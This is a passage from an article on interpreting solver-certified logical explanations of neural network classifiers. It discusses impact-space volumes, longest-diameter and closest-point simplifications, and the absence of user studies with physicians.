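| Slice at x2 = 1 | 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4 | 98% |
| Projection: covered for some x2 | none | 100% |
| Covered for every x2 | 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 16 | 73% |

The projection includes the corner x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, although the network gives those values class 1 only if x2 = 0. The slice is accurate only for x2 = 1. Only the picture in the last row shows which values of x1 and x3 are enough by themselves, and its condition is itself an explanation.

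An explanation can look much larger in a two-dimensional picture than it is in the full domain. *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) estimated the volume of impact spaces for the heart-attack model by drawing random points. With the "weak" option, explanations filled 49% of the area on average in two-dimensional snapshots but only 0.35% of the full 13-dimensional domain. With the "strong" option, they filled about 0.0008% of the domain. Drawing 100,000 points took 3.6 seconds and gave an average error of 15%, while drawing 10 million took 97 seconds and gave an error of 1%.

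### The longest diameter and the point closest to the origin

Leopardi and colleagues also replace a long formula with a simpler object inside its impact space. One such object is the longest diameter, the longest straight line segment that fits inside. They consider only convex impact spaces, in which a segment lies entirely inside if its end points do. The segment is therefore a correct explanation too, though a much narrower one. For one patient they get

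```
0.3 ≤ age ≤ 1   and   cholesterol = −0.096·age + 0.24
```

with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Along this segment, age covers 70% of its range while cholesterol changes by only about 7% of its own, and the class stays the same.

Leopardi and colleagues suggest that the segment reveals a linear relation between the features that can guide a medical expert. The example network gives a reason for caution, because the impact space of 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0 contains three of the cube's four long diagonals, all equally long. The features x1 and x2 rise together along the diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 4), but x2 rises as x1 falls along the one from (4, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 4). Both segments are correct explanations, but their directions come from the corners of the domain, not from the network's weights. Leopardi and colleagues do set aside nearly spherical regions, where the longest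 direction means little, including four of their pictured examples.

For images, the explanation uses the point of the impact space closest to the origin, which is an image in which every pixel is 0 (black in MNIST). The formula minimises the distance to this black image, although Kolárik and colleagues describe the result as the point closest to the original image. The result is a dark image that the network provably still puts in the same class. With the "strong" option, these images looked like dense, recognisable digits, and with "weak" they were sparse and fuzzy. Leopardi and colleagues take this to suggest that "strong" explanations suit images better.

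The pictures may be clearer only because the explanations are narrower. In the example network, the "weak" explanation contains the origin, so its closest point to the origin is (0, 0, 0) and the picture would be blank. The "strong" explanation, 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17, excludes the origin, and its closest point is about (1.67, 0, 1.39).

This point also doesn't show which features must be positive, although Leopardi and colleagues use it for that purpose. Both x1 and x3 are positive at this point, but (4, 0, 0) satisfies the same explanation with x3 = 0. A bright pixel in such an image may therefore be only one of several ways to keep the class unchanged.

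### Tests with people

There appears to be no published user study of solver-certified explanations. Leopardi and colleagues present their methods as useful to physicians, but their experiments did not involve physicians.

The closest results concern explanations without a formal guarantee. In *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), three native English speakers used either logical rules or explanations based on linear regression to judge the sentiment of texts. Their answers matched the model's predictions better when they used the rules, but three people are too few to settle much.

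A larger study of other kinds of explanation was less encouraging. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 participants guessed a model's predictions on reviews and edited the reviews to lower its confidence. None of the explanations helped them guess the predictions, although two kinds helped with the editing. Haufe and colleagues point to a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve people's performance or their ability to tell when a model was right.

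Researchers could adapt existing user-study designs to certified explanations. An experiment described in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) used a model that decides whether someone is exercising. Half the participants saw "why not" rules, and the other half saw "why" rules, such as "not exercising, because body temperature is below 37 and pace is below 3", which have the form of a sufficient condition. In the study for *VisionLogic* (2025), online participants saw 5, 10 and then 15 images with explanations and the model's decisions, then predicted its decisions on 7 new images without explanations.

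A test of how well people understand certified explanations would need to allow the answer "cannot tell" as well as the classes. Someone who has understood "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" should predict class 1 for (1, 4, 3) but answer "cannot tell" for (4, 1, 0), which the explanation does not cover. A test that forces a choice between the classes would count a lucky guess about the second input as understanding.
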